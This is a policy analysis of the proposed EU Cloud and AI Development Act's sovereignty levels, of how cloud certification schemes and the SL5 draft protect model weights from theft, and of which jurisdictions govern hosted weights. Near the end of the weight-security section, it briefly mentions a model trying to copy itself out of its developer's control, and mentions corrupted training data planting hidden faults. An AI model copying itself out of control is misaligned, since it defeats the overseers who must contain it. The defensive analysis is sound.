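The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would require public bodies in the EU to buy cloud services that meet one of four sovereignty levels, called Union assurance levels. Foreign-owned providers could reach level 1 fairly easily and level 2 with difficulty. Levels 3 and 4 would require European control, except for providers from approved countries at level 3.

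Besides the sovereignty levels, the proposed Act includes measures to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026), a law firm's overview.

### Who would have to follow the rules?

The European Commission's proposal would require ministries, city councils, public hospitals and the EU's own institutions to use at least level 1 for cloud services they buy for their own use. They would need level 2, 3 or 4 for activities that help to preserve public order. A provider without any level could still sell to private customers.

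In exceptional cases, public buyers could depart from these rules if no recognised service met their needs, provided they had not caused this by writing the tender too narrowly, or if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids. They could also cite disproportionate cost, which the Commission does not define. List prices for the hyperscalers' "sovereign" offerings are often 10 to 30 per cent above their ordinary prices, so how widely buyers could use this exception depends largely on whether a premium of that size counts as disproportionate.

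Private companies in critical sectors such as energy and banking could choose whether to assess their own cloud risks, but the Commission could later require some of them to assess those risks and reduce any they found. It also expects companies in regulated industries to copy the public sector's requirements. Opponents of the EUCS ownership rules had feared that those rules would spread in a similar way.

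Parliament, the Council and the Commission aim to finish negotiating by the end of 2027. The Act would apply a year after it entered into force, so public buyers would probably have to comply from about early 2029. A public body that had to change provider after a risk assessment would have at most 12 months to move. France allows up to 18 months, and its Health Data Hub needed longer.

### What counts as public order?

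Each member state would carry out a risk assessment by the time the Act applied and repeat it at least every two years. It would identify public activities that use the cloud and help preserve public order, in sectors such as energy and health or areas such as defence, border control and justice. For each activity, it would consider how sensitive the data are and what would happen if a foreign state gained access to them or interrupted the service. It would then choose level 2, 3 or 4. The Commission would write the method and could set a different level if it found a member state's choice unsuitable.

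One organisation could need several levels. A public water company might run its payroll and billing at level 1, while the systems that monitor the water and warn of incidents would need a higher level.

The Commission does not define "public order" in the proposal, but it counts economic security risks among public order concerns. It chose the term partly because trade law uses it. The WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement requires the EU to open many public tenders to companies from other signatories, including the United States, but allows measures necessary to protect public order. A short list of sensitive activities would fit that exception fairly well. The general duty to use level 1 is harder to justify under the exception, because it would cover even a town library's catalogue. But foreign companies would have less reason to challenge level 1, because it excludes far fewer of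 them.

The Commission estimates that 70 per cent of public uses would need level 1, 20 per cent level 2, 9 per cent level 3 and 1 per cent level 4. The evidence is thin. The Commission spoke to three authorities that represent about 200 public buyers and compared the result with French figures. In those figures, about 10 per cent of public uses need more protection than SecNumCloud offers, and SecNumCloud suits between a fifth and a quarter of the other 90 per cent, or 18 to 22.5 per cent of all uses. The Commission rounds this to 20 per cent for level 2.

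The national assessments could produce quite different shares. The estimate also counts uses rather than spending, so a few expensive defence systems could make levels 3 and 4 much more than 10 per cent of the market by value.

### The four levels compared

The criteria are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). A service that fails any criterion at a level cannot reach that level or a higher one.

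| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Establishment | Provider in the EU | Provider and subcontractors in the EU | As level 2 | As level 2 |
| Location | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU, unless the buyer requires otherwise | Infrastructure in the EU; customer data too, unless the buyer requires otherwise | As level 2 | Infrastructure in the EU; sensitive data always in the EU |
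| Staff | No citizenship rule; support may come from outside the EU, with safeguards | In the EU; EU citizens if the buyer asks for them | EU citizens in the EU, with security clearance where appropriate | As level 3 |
| Foreign control | Allowed | Allowed if safeguards prevent foreign access, disruption and sanctions | Not allowed, except from approved countries | Not allowed |
| Cybersecurity certificate | None; provider shows that it meets state-of-the-art standards | EUCS "substantial" | EUCS "substantial" | EUCS "high" |
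| Software supply chain | Provider discloses its subcontractors | Full list of components; no remote tampering; code audits of foreign security components; migration plan | As level 2 | As level 2, and no foreign control over how the software develops |

From level 2 upwards, the provider also may not let a foreign company use data from the service to train its AI systems.

Level 1 excludes any provider controlled by a third country, or by a company based in one, if that country's law makes providers report software flaws to its authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. This criterion seems aimed at China, which since 2021 has required companies to report flaws to a ministry within 48 hours.

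The criteria do not cover hardware, so a level 4 cloud could run entirely on American chips. This may make level 4 easier to reach than SEAL-4 in the Commission's earlier framework, for which imported chips are an obstacle. But a provider could keep its level 4 recognition even if an American export ban left it unable to replace broken machines.

EUCS does not exist yet, so national certification schemes would take its place where there are any. Elsewhere, providers would have to show that they meet the highest standards under EU law. The evidence the Commission lists includes a certificate from a national authority. SecNumCloud fits this well because a state agency grants the qualification, while C5 produces an auditor's report and so fits less well, though the list is only indicative. A German provider could also seek a certificate under CEN/TS 18026, a European technical specification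 that grew out of the work on EUCS.

The rules on subcontractors cover only companies with a direct contract with the provider, so a European subcontractor could rent its machines from an American company that the rules don't cover. CISPE made a similar complaint about Germany's C3A. Under the Commission's list of evidence, auditors should check that no outside company can reach customer data without authorisation. That check would close much of the gap if auditors examined the whole chain of subcontractors.

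### How would a service get its level?

For level 1, the provider assesses itself and publishes a statement that it complies. A national authority then checks the evidence, but if the provider is a small or medium-sized company, every member state must accept its statement automatically. This saves smaller firms money, but nobody outside the company checks the claim before a public body relies on it.

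The higher levels require an outside audit:

1. The provider hires and pays an independent auditor, who issues a positive or negative opinion.
2. The authority in the country where the provider has its main establishment has 60 days to assess the audit.
3. If it intends to approve the service, the authorities in other member states have 60 days to object.
4. If they still disagree, an objecting authority can refer the case to the Commission, which makes a binding decision.
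5. An approved service goes into a public register, and its level counts throughout the EU.

Approval would take about four months after the audit if nobody raised any questions, and an auditor would review the service every year. The procedure combines an audit by a private auditor, as in C5, with a decision by a public authority, as in SecNumCloud. If a provider had its head office in Dublin, the Irish authority would decide. French officials could object and take the case to the Commission, but could not reject the service themselves.

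The Commission's draft still has inconsistencies. One paragraph bars auditors who have audited the same provider under the Act in the past ten years, but another lets the same auditor carry out the yearly review.

### How would auditors test for foreign control?

The Commission uses the definition of control in the European Defence Fund rules, which is the ability to exercise decisive influence over a company, directly or through other companies. Unlike ANSSI in SecNumCloud, the Commission sets no cap on foreign shareholdings.

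The auditor would start with everyone who holds at least 5 per cent of the capital or votes, and trace each holding to its ultimate owner. Shareholders who reach 5 per cent together through a voting agreement would count too. The auditor would then find out who appoints the directors, what majority a strategic decision needs and who can veto one.

Companies can also influence a cloud provider without owning shares in it. A very long supply contract with a software maker may count as control if it comes with structural links and gives the maker power similar to a shareholder's. A loan may count if the provider depends on the lender so heavily that the lender could demand a say in the provider's strategy.

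These invented cases show how the results could differ from those under SecNumCloud's ownership rules:

| Position of a non-EU company | SecNumCloud's ownership rules | Proposed control test |
|---|---|---|
| Holds 30%, but a European owner can always outvote it | Fails | Probably passes |
| Holds 15% and can veto the budget | Fails | Probably fails |
| Holds 10% and has made a loan that the provider cannot replace | Passes | Could fail |
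| Holds 10% and supplies all the software under a 15-year contract | Passes | Could fail |

The control test is harder to evade than a cap but less predictable. It is easy to check whether a shareholding exceeds 24%, but two competent auditors might disagree about whether the same loan gives the lender control. Eurosmart (2026), a trade association for digital security companies, therefore reasonably calls for "robust, consistent and comparable" assessment methods across the Union. The proposal would empower the Commission to meet this demand by issuing detailed audit rules. Until it did, providers would have an incentive to look for a lenient auditor, although other member states' right to object would limit this.

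### Could American companies reach level 3?

Under Article 18, the Commission could approve third countries whose companies would be allowed to control a level 3 provider. The annex refers to Article 19 instead, but that article covers self-assessment, so the reference is almost certainly a mistake.

A country would have to meet all six conditions:

- The EU recognises its data protection as adequate.
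- It has no measures that would let it use its control over a provider in conflict with the Data Act's limits on foreign access to non-personal data.
- It cannot make providers interrupt a service or apply sanctions that EU or national law does not accept.
- It does not impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology.
- It keeps its market open to European cloud services.
- It gives European providers equivalent access to its public contracts.

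The United States would struggle to meet the first four conditions. The EU recognises American data protection as adequate only for companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, and the Commission would have to take that limit into account. The CLOUD Act is an obstacle to the second condition and American sanctions law to the third, while American export controls restrict the supply of advanced chips. Section 702 has lapsed, which would help on data access if Congress did not renew it, but the other powers would remain. An American provider could not change any of this, however well it ran its European data centres.

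Before publishing the proposal, the Commission discussed its options with Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, among others. All three have adequacy decisions but also have their own sanctions laws, so a literal reading of the third condition could exclude them too. The Commission would probably consider how closely a country's sanctions matched the EU's, which leaves it considerable room for political judgement.

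A provider under an approved country's control would still have to show that its foreign owner could not read customer data or disrupt the service. It would also have to allow reasonable access to its code. Level 4 has no exception for approved countries.

### Three providers

The criteria would probably give these results for three typical providers:

| Provider | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
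|---|---|---|---|---|
| American-owned, with data centres and staff in the EU | Yes | Possible, but hard to prove | No, unless the EU approves the United States | No |
| European joint venture that runs American software | Yes | Yes, with a plan for leaving the software | Possible | No |
| European-owned, running open-source software | Yes | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |

At level 2, the American-owned provider would have to show that it is "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with foreign requests for customer data. The requirement includes encrypted data, so letting customers hold the keys would not be enough. The parent company would have to give up its access to the systems, and the European subsidiary would have to be able to run the service if the parent stopped cooperating.

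The Commission thinks some foreign companies could manage this, but it writes in the proposal that the tailored services that providers have launched so far do not solve the problem of extraterritorial law. If both statements are right, the hyperscalers would have to go well beyond what they sell today to qualify.

Another apparent drafting error would, if read literally, close level 2 to American-owned providers as well. In its list of audit evidence, the Commission asks foreign-controlled providers to show that it has approved their home country, without limiting this to level 3. Auditors would probably not read the list that way, because it is not binding and the criteria themselves require approval only at level 3.

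The joint venture's result is the hardest to predict. The Commission's examples put such ventures at level 2, and S3NS, which runs Google's technology under French control, is the obvious model. But a note in the annexes says that joint ventures with foreign companies "can qualify for this level", which may mean level 3 because the phrase comes shortly after a reference to that level. An auditor would have to decide whether a minority shareholder that also supplied the whole cloud system had a decisive influence on the company.

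Even at level 2, the venture would need a plan for replacing the American software if the supplier failed or its government imposed restrictions. Auditors should ask for one or more alternatives, tests and a plan for switching. If no equivalent software existed, the venture would need an alternative that kept at least the basic functions running. This is much harder for a company that takes its entire cloud from one supplier than for one that buys a single database.

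The European provider should reach level 3 without much trouble if its staff are EU citizens. Any American subsidiary must have no access to the systems that hold European customers' data, no administrator accounts and no authority to instruct European staff. This would address the weakness in SecNumCloud that the Ontario order to OVHcloud's subsidiary exposed.

Level 4 is less certain because it bars foreign companies from materially influencing how the software develops or how quickly its flaws are fixed. Many open-source projects, including Linux, depend heavily on American companies and foundations. But an auditor could reasonably conclude that nobody controls code that anyone may copy and change. The Commission would require providers to warn customers if a foreign foundation took control of an open-source program, which suggests that such control would not automatically disqualify the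 software. A provider could also maintain its own version, but this would be very expensive for a project as large as Linux.

### What would happen to SecNumCloud?

The August 2026 order that Boero reported is already binding, so French state bodies would have to keep using SecNumCloud for their most sensitive data until the Act applied. The proposal itself draws heavily on SecNumCloud. *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes it as an attempt to scale up ideas that France has tested. Le Monde Informatique's *Le règlement européen sur le cloud et l'IA s'inspire du SecNumCloud* also compares it to the French scheme.

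Once the Act applied, the two sets of rules could conflict. If a German provider with a 30 per cent American shareholder gained recognition at level 3, every member state would have to accept that level, but the provider would fail ANSSI's 24 per cent cap. EU regulations take precedence over national law, so a French ministry that rejected the provider because of the cap would probably face a legal challenge. France could reply that national security remains a national responsibility, but that argument would not cover all the data for which France now requires SecNumCloud.

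France could preserve most of the protection by assigning these data to level 3 or 4 in its own risk assessment. Level 2 would offer weaker protection because it admits foreign-controlled providers. But the Commission used SecNumCloud to roughly estimate demand for level 2, reasoning that the same types of provider could qualify. France and the Commission may therefore disagree about which level should replace SecNumCloud.

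The French government might not need to repeal its rules, since they already allow equivalent European certification. It could treat level 3 as equivalent, and SecNumCloud could remain the security certificate until EUCS was ready. The Act would go further than current French law for French city councils, which do not have to use SecNumCloud but would need at least a level 1 cloud.

### Who supports the levels, and who objects?

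The European Parliamentary Research Service reports that several European stakeholders support the proposed sovereignty levels, while others, mostly from outside the EU, consider them discriminatory and worry about market access.

One supporter, the French provider Clever Cloud, welcomes the move away from simply dividing services into sovereign and non-sovereign. Its *From Framework to Impact* (2026) praises the use of criteria that auditors can verify. The company stands to gain from these criteria because it has already won EU business as part of a group that reached SEAL-3. CISPE's objection to the weighted score in the Commission's earlier framework applies less to the proposed levels, since a service must meet every criterion.

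The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) reports that non-EU providers want the European market to stay open, including for public contracts. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU cloud law faces strong lobbying despite momentum, senior official says*, reports that a senior Commission official addressed this concern before the proposal appeared. The official said the intention was to make sovereignty measurable after growing concern about "kill switches", not to exclude companies.

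The official's answer is convincing for level 1 and partly for level 2, where a foreign-owned provider can qualify through its conduct. It fails for levels 3 and 4 because the criterion there is who controls the company. An American-owned company would not qualify for either level even if it had never disclosed a European customer's file. The better defence is that these levels would cover only about a tenth of public uses, if the Commission's estimate is right.

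The opposite objection is that if 70 per cent of public uses needed only level 1, most public uses could stay on clouds that American courts can reach. The Commission would probably reply that these are ordinary systems whose exposure does not threaten public order. That is reasonable for stock lists, but the Commission's own examples include payroll and recruitment, which contain personal data about every public employee.

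In December 2025, the Council asked for an Act with common criteria for sovereign clouds that would address the risks of extraterritorial law, and Parliament has also called for stronger digital sovereignty. These calls support the Commission's aim but do not commit either institution to its control test or its ban on foreign control at level 3. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) expects the levels to be one of the main political disputes when the two negotiate. LeMagIT's *CADA Act* (2026) warned on 27 November that the final text might drop the advantage the draft gives European providers.

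Parliament and the Council also have to decide how much to leave to the Commission. Under the proposal, the Commission could amend the criteria and would have to review them at least every 18 months. Technology changes quickly enough to justify letting the Commission update the list of audit evidence. But changing the criteria on foreign control this way would raise the same legal objection as the EUCS ownership rules did. If the Commission later dropped the ban on foreign control at level 3, or extended it to level 2, the EU's Court of Justice would probably have to decide whether it had exceeded its powers.

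## How far do these schemes protect model weights from theft?

C5 and SecNumCloud probably make it much harder for ordinary criminals to steal model weights from a cloud provider, but neither would reliably stop a well-funded state. AWS presents C5 as a way to show security against "common cyber-attacks", and ANSSI describes SecNumCloud in similar terms, but the owner of a frontier model also needs protection from less common attacks.

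### What makes weights hard to protect?

A tenth of a model's weights is almost useless to a thief, unlike a tenth of a hospital's records. But the complete set is small for its value. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and would take about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

Encrypting the stored weights protects them only until someone runs the model. A large model does not fit on one accelerator, so the operator spreads it across many, and each holds part of the weights in readable form unless the chip can shield them. Training creates more copies because developers save the weights at intervals in case a machine fails.

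An audit of a cloud provider does not cover copies of the weights kept elsewhere, such as on a researcher's laptop. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops, but expects developers to increasingly restrict them to data centres.

### RAND's five levels and what followed

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They rank a system by the strongest attacker it could probably withstand:

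| Security level | Attacker the system could probably withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

The security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-authored the research, summarises the method in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The team identified 38 kinds of attack and estimated how feasible each was for each type of attacker. An attacker needs only one route that works, so a developer cannot make up for careless staff vetting with excellent encryption.

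In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo proposed an American national effort to reach the top level and warned that AI models would increasingly help weaker attackers too. If that is right, a system could drop to a lower level without any change to its defences.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has since begun to turn the top level into detailed requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is its first draft, published in March 2026. It assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 people working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of anything public.

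The design starts with a network with no outside connection. Inside it, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", groups of machines that run only code the developer has tested and signed. Each enclave occupies a single building, and a physical limit on outgoing data is meant to prevent theft even if every other defence fails.

The limit works because weights are much larger than the text a model produces. At one megabit per second, the one-terabyte model would take about 93 days to copy out, while the same connection could carry roughly 20,000 words of text every second. That is plenty for a research team but not for a chatbot with millions of users. If the chatbot needed one gigabit per second, a thief who could use the whole connection could copy out the model in just over two hours.

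The limit also makes work harder for the developer, who has to move anything too large for the connection on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extends the scale again, this time to the know-how behind the models. It identifies 44 kinds of attack and proposes five further levels. A developer can keep weights in a few secure places, but a valuable training technique may be in code, documents and people's heads, and no cloud certificate could prevent an employee from giving it away in a short conversation.

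Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but this does not commit either company to follow it. The task force wants developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to.

### What does the EU's code of practice require?

Developers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice make a firmer commitment, though to a less demanding standard. The European Commission released the code on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. The Commission says the part on safety and security concerns only the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that this part might show what the world will come to expect of frontier developers.

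Signatories commit to protecting these models against theft and unauthorised access throughout their life, until they publish the weights or securely delete them. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes the main measures for unreleased weights:

- keep a secure register of every device and location that stores them
- prevent unauthorised copying to devices the company does not manage
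- protect them in transit, in permanent storage and in temporary storage
- admit only necessary staff to data centres and other sensitive workplaces, and inspect these places for unauthorised people and devices.

Each signatory must also state which attackers its measures are meant to stop, so two companies with similar models could set different goals. However, the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) generally calls for measures that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method conclusively rules out the risk.

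Signatories need not apply the commitment to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model, but each new open model can release some developers from the duty.

The code does not appear to require C5, SecNumCloud or any other cloud scheme. A developer could still use a C5 report as evidence that the provider controls access to its data centres. The report would help less with the register of copies, because it lists where the provider stores customer data but not every machine that holds a particular file. If the provider's systems copy files automatically, the developer needs a way to locate the copies.

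### Does the attestation cover the cluster?

A C5 attestation for a cloud does not necessarily cover the provider's accelerators, because the provider decides which service the auditor assesses (Dethlefs and Nelms, 2025, *C5:2025 Community Draft and Major Changes*). Whether a SecNumCloud qualification for "infrastructure" covers accelerators also needs checking, since ANSSI's decision on S3NS does not mention them.

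A developer that rents a cluster depends on the accelerators, the fast network between them, the storage, and the software that assigns work to the machines, and a C5 audit may not cover all of these. For example, a provider might have its ordinary virtual machines and storage audited, then launch its accelerator cluster six months later. The developer would then store the weights on an attested service but decrypt them on one that no C5 auditor had examined.

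Model-serving products need a separate check because the provider takes over work that the developer would do on rented machines. The provider loads the weights onto its own machines, decrypts them and runs the model for the developer's customers. The developer should check that the system description names the product, and ask which subcontractors can reach the machines.

The BSI's separate catalogue for AI, the *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* (AIC4), would not fill this gap by itself. It adds criteria on subjects such as robustness, data quality, explainability and bias, and its "security and robustness" criteria might help against some attacks on a model. But the catalogue is mainly about whether an AI service works properly, and a service can work properly even if its model is easy to steal.

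Dethlefs and Nelms report that the 2025 draft of the new C5 let providers use AI tools to manage security flaws, as long as human experts still made the decisions. This provision was meant to control how providers use AI, not to protect models that customers store with them.

### What would a developer have to add?

Suppose a developer in Munich rents a cluster whose provider has a C5:2026 attestation that really does include the accelerators. C5 groups its criteria by domain, such as CRY for cryptography, IDM for identity management and HR for staff. The developer would still have work to do in every area that matters for weights:

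| Protection | C5:2026 | Developer's duty | SecNumCloud | Gap for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage encryption | CRY; OPS-34 and OPS-35 for containers | Encrypt every copy, including those saved during training | 10.1 | Does not protect weights while the model runs |
| Key custody | Key management criteria in CRY | Hold the keys and release them only to machines it has checked | 10.5 | Provider may be able to use the keys unless the developer prevents it |
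| Administrator access | IDM | Limit its own administrators; require two people to approve any export | 9.6 and 12.12 | An administrator who turns dishonest may reach readable weights |
| Outgoing data | OPS-34 and OPS-35: detect unexpected flows from containers | Cap the volume that can leave the machines holding weights | 12.14 | Detection may come after the copy has left |
| Separation of customers | New criteria on client separation | Rent whole machines, and separate storage and networks where possible | 13.2 | Customers may still share equipment |
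| Confidential computing | OPS-32 and OPS-33 | Check hardware and code remotely before releasing keys | No separate requirement | May not protect the accelerators and the links between them |
| Staff vetting | HR | Vet everyone who can reach the weights | 7.1 | Falls well short of a government security clearance |

The duties in the third column go beyond C5's corresponding customer criteria, which are general enough to suit a company that stores invoices. A developer that met only those criteria would probably have sensible backups and login rules but no limit on outgoing data.

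The schemes differ most from the SL5 design in how they handle outgoing data. KolTEQ reports that C5:2026 requires container network security that can detect unexpected data flows, and ANSSI requires providers to monitor traffic leaving their infrastructure. Monitoring is useful against a slow theft, but at 10 gigabits per second somebody would have to notice the alarm and act within 13 minutes.

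The developer can cap outbound traffic in the cloud's network settings, but the provider's administrators, or anyone who takes over one of their accounts, may be able to change those settings. A physical limit is much stronger because nobody can remove it through software. The developer would have to negotiate one with the provider, which is realistic for a customer that rents a whole building but not for one that rents twenty machines.

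Administrators are also a risk when they work outside the data centre. According to KPMG, C5:2026 now takes account of the risks of working from home. Rules on home working help prevent careless mistakes, but they do not remove the administrator's access. The weights would be safer if nobody could copy them without a colleague's approval.

According to heise online, the new catalogue defines terms such as "partition" and "shared zone" and requires providers to disclose how they divide their zones. A model developer can use these disclosures to find out which equipment it shares with other customers. For valuable weights it should probably share none, even though that makes the cluster more expensive.

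The gap in vetting is the hardest for a private company to close. Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of clearance, with interviews of the employee and references at the upper grades. Only staff with the highest grade could enter the protected areas unescorted, and they would have to work in pairs. Thiergart and colleagues consider this the closest a company can come to a government clearance, but leave open whether it would be enough. The proposed EU sovereignty levels would help a little, since levels 3 and 4 require security clearance for staff "where appropriate".

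### Can confidential computing close the gap?

Confidential computing is the most promising addition for rented machines because it could protect weights while the model runs. In principle, the developer would release the key only after checking the hardware and code, and the provider's administrators could not read the decrypted weights.

NIST, the US standards agency, calls the technique a "critical advancement" in a 2026 draft on AI workloads in the cloud. ANSSI is more cautious. In its position paper on the technique, it emphasises current limitations and asks providers to let customers check all the hardware and software on which the protection depends. For a large model, that includes every accelerator in the cluster. If the developer can check only the main processor, it has to trust the provider about the accelerators, which hold most of the weights.

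Current accelerators do not yet meet all the requirements of the SL5 design. Thiergart and colleagues note that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking depend on a protected area in the main processor, so the accelerator cannot defend itself independently. Chip makers also generally do not promise protection against physical attacks. This is a serious omission for a rented cluster, because the provider's staff can touch the machines and the developer usually cannot visit them.

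Confidential virtual machines are supposed to keep a customer's work private from the cloud's administrators. Eisoldt, Galanou and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Cloudy View on Trust Relationships of CVMs* that they fall short in public clouds. The customer gains little if it must rely on the same provider to confirm that the protection works. C5:2026 should make this dependence easier to judge, since providers must say how much of the check the customer controls.

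A developer may have to wait for that information, because many reports probably still use the 2020 edition, which has no criteria on confidential computing. Even under the new edition, a provider that does not offer confidential computing could presumably argue that OPS-32 and OPS-33 do not apply to it. The developer should therefore read the entries for these two criteria instead of relying on the auditor's overall opinion.

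New chips will take even longer. Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security features take years to develop, and that developers cannot influence a chip once its maker has designed it.

### Which thieves would the schemes stop?

There is no official conversion between the European schemes and RAND's levels, and they measure different things. A C5 auditor judges whether the provider's controls meet a list of criteria, while RAND's question is which attacker would fail. A rough comparison is still possible:

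| Threat | Help from C5 or SecNumCloud |
|---|---|
| Opportunistic criminals | Substantial, if the developer also does its part |
| Organised criminals | Useful, but the developer needs stronger controls around the weights |
| A dishonest employee of the provider | Some, through vetting, logs and limits on access |
| A dishonest employee of the developer | Very little |
| A state's ordinary operations | Some obstacles, but no basis for confidence |
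| A state's top-priority operation | Far too little |
| Imitation of the model from its answers | None to speak of |

On this reading, a well-run cloud with a C5 attestation might support SL2. A developer that adds customer-held keys, strict limits on outgoing data and careful vetting might reach SL3 on the same cloud. SecNumCloud is a somewhat stronger starting point, because evaluators check every provider against all the scheme's requirements and a security auditor tries to break into the administration interfaces. These levels are estimates. A careless developer would be below SL2 on either cloud.

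SL5 is probably out of reach on an ordinary public cloud, whatever certificate the provider holds, because customers manage a public cloud over the internet and the SL5 network has no outside connection. A developer could perhaps rent a building with power and cooling and run its own isolated machines there, and operators of shared data centres have taken part in the task force. But the BSI and ANSSI did not write their rules for that kind of service.

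The SL5 draft is also based on American rather than European standards. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an addition to NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and took its rules for buildings from US standards for handling secret intelligence. They plan to compare later versions with the US government's strictest cloud requirements. A European provider that has spent years preparing for C5 or SecNumCloud could reuse much of its ordinary security work, but neither scheme contains much about shielded rooms or weight enclaves.

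Some threats to a model have no close equivalent in ordinary cloud security. A rival can learn from a model's answers without access to its weights, and corrupted training data can cause a hidden fault even if nobody steals the model. Thiergart and colleagues also want to guard against a model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's control. They treat such a model as a kind of insider and expect many of the same defences to work, though their first draft has no measures specifically for it.

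### Would a "high" certificate change the result?

A certificate at the "high" level of EUCS would come much closer to what a frontier developer needs than one at "substantial", but it would not be enough to protect weights from the strongest states. Under the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, evaluations at "high" are meant to minimise the risk of state-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources. Evaluations at "substantial", the level on which the BSI based much of C5:2026, are meant for attackers with limited skills and resources.

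No provider can get that certificate yet. The nearest substitute is the European specification CEN/TS 18026. According to iTeh Standards' *Three-level approach for a set of cybersecurity requirements for cloud services*, the specification has 20 categories of requirements, which become more detailed and rigorous from the basic level to the high level.

The main improvement at "high" is penetration testing, but even a good test involves far less effort than the attack that SL5 assumes. Five specialists trying to break into a cloud for four weeks would put in 20 person-weeks, while a thousand people working for two years would put in about 104,000, more than 5,000 times as much. The specialists could find many of the flaws a criminal gang would use, but their failure to get in would be weak evidence that the cloud could withstand a state that could keep trying for years.

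A "high" certificate would still describe only the provider. It would not show whether the developer had left a copy of the weights on a laptop or allowed forty researchers to export them. Other things being equal, a developer should choose the cloud with the stronger certificate. But if the developer can afford only one improvement, it would often gain more by reducing the number of people and machines that can access the weights.

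## Whose law governs model weights on a European cloud?

Up to three countries' laws can govern the same copy of a model's weights: those of the country where the machines are, the cloud provider's home country and the developer's home country. SecNumCloud and the proposed EU levels deal mainly with the provider. In June 2026 the American government acted through a developer instead, when it ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to cut off foreign users of its two newest models.

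### Four ways to host a model

The table compares four arrangements. In the first three, the developer keeps the weights secret. A "qualified" cloud is one with SecNumCloud qualification.

| Arrangement | Who can receive an order to hand over the weights? | Who can receive an order to stop the service? | Who holds the keys? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US developer, US-owned cloud in Europe | Developer and provider, from American authorities; the provider's European subsidiary, from European ones | The same companies | Developer, if it rents machines and manages its own keys; otherwise usually the provider |
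| US developer, qualified cloud | Developer, from American authorities; provider, from European ones | The same companies | Ideally the developer, but the provider's staff may be able to reach readable weights while the model runs |
| European developer, US-owned cloud | Provider, from American authorities; both companies, from European ones | The same companies | As in the first row |
| Open weights, qualified cloud | Nobody needs an order for weights that anyone can download; the customer or provider could receive one for a version the customer has adapted | Provider, from European authorities | Customer, for its adapted version and its data |

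Usually, a US developer's model is hosted on a US-owned cloud. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Fable 5, one of the two models in the June order, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). If the weights are stored in Frankfurt, German authorities gain some legal power over them, but US authorities still have theirs.

**A US developer on a qualified cloud** is rarer. The nearest well-known example is the plan OpenAI and SAP announced in September 2025 to offer OpenAI's models to German public bodies on Delos, SAP's cloud built on Microsoft technology. Such a host makes it harder for a US court to get the weights from the cloud provider, but the court could order the developer to produce its own copy. The host's independence therefore protects users' prompts and files much more than it protects the weights.

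Even that protection depends on what the developer keeps. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable 5 to be retained for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. An American order could compel Anthropic to hand over any of that data it holds itself.

A European developer on a US-owned cloud has the most to gain from leaving it. In May 2025, for example, the French company Mistral launched Mistral Medium 3, a model with secret weights, on Amazon's cloud as well as its own platform. American investigators could use a CLOUD Act warrant to get such weights from the cloud provider, but only as evidence of a crime, such as when they suspected a European developer of building its model from stolen American weights. They could not lawfully use a warrant just to copy a rival's model. Sanctions or export controls could stop the service without any suspected crime, so a shutdown is probably the greater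 legal risk.

**Open weights on a qualified cloud** give foreign governments the least leverage. The developer can stop publishing new versions but cannot recall copies that customers have already downloaded. Mistral publishes the weights of some of its models and belongs, with S3NS, to the Proximus group that won part of the Commission's cloud tender in April 2026. In principle, an EU institution could use such a group to run open weights on a qualified cloud.

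### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government issued an export control directive requiring Anthropic to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, attributes the order to the Commerce Department.

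Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including American customers, because the US order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The government had not ordered a general shutdown, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*.

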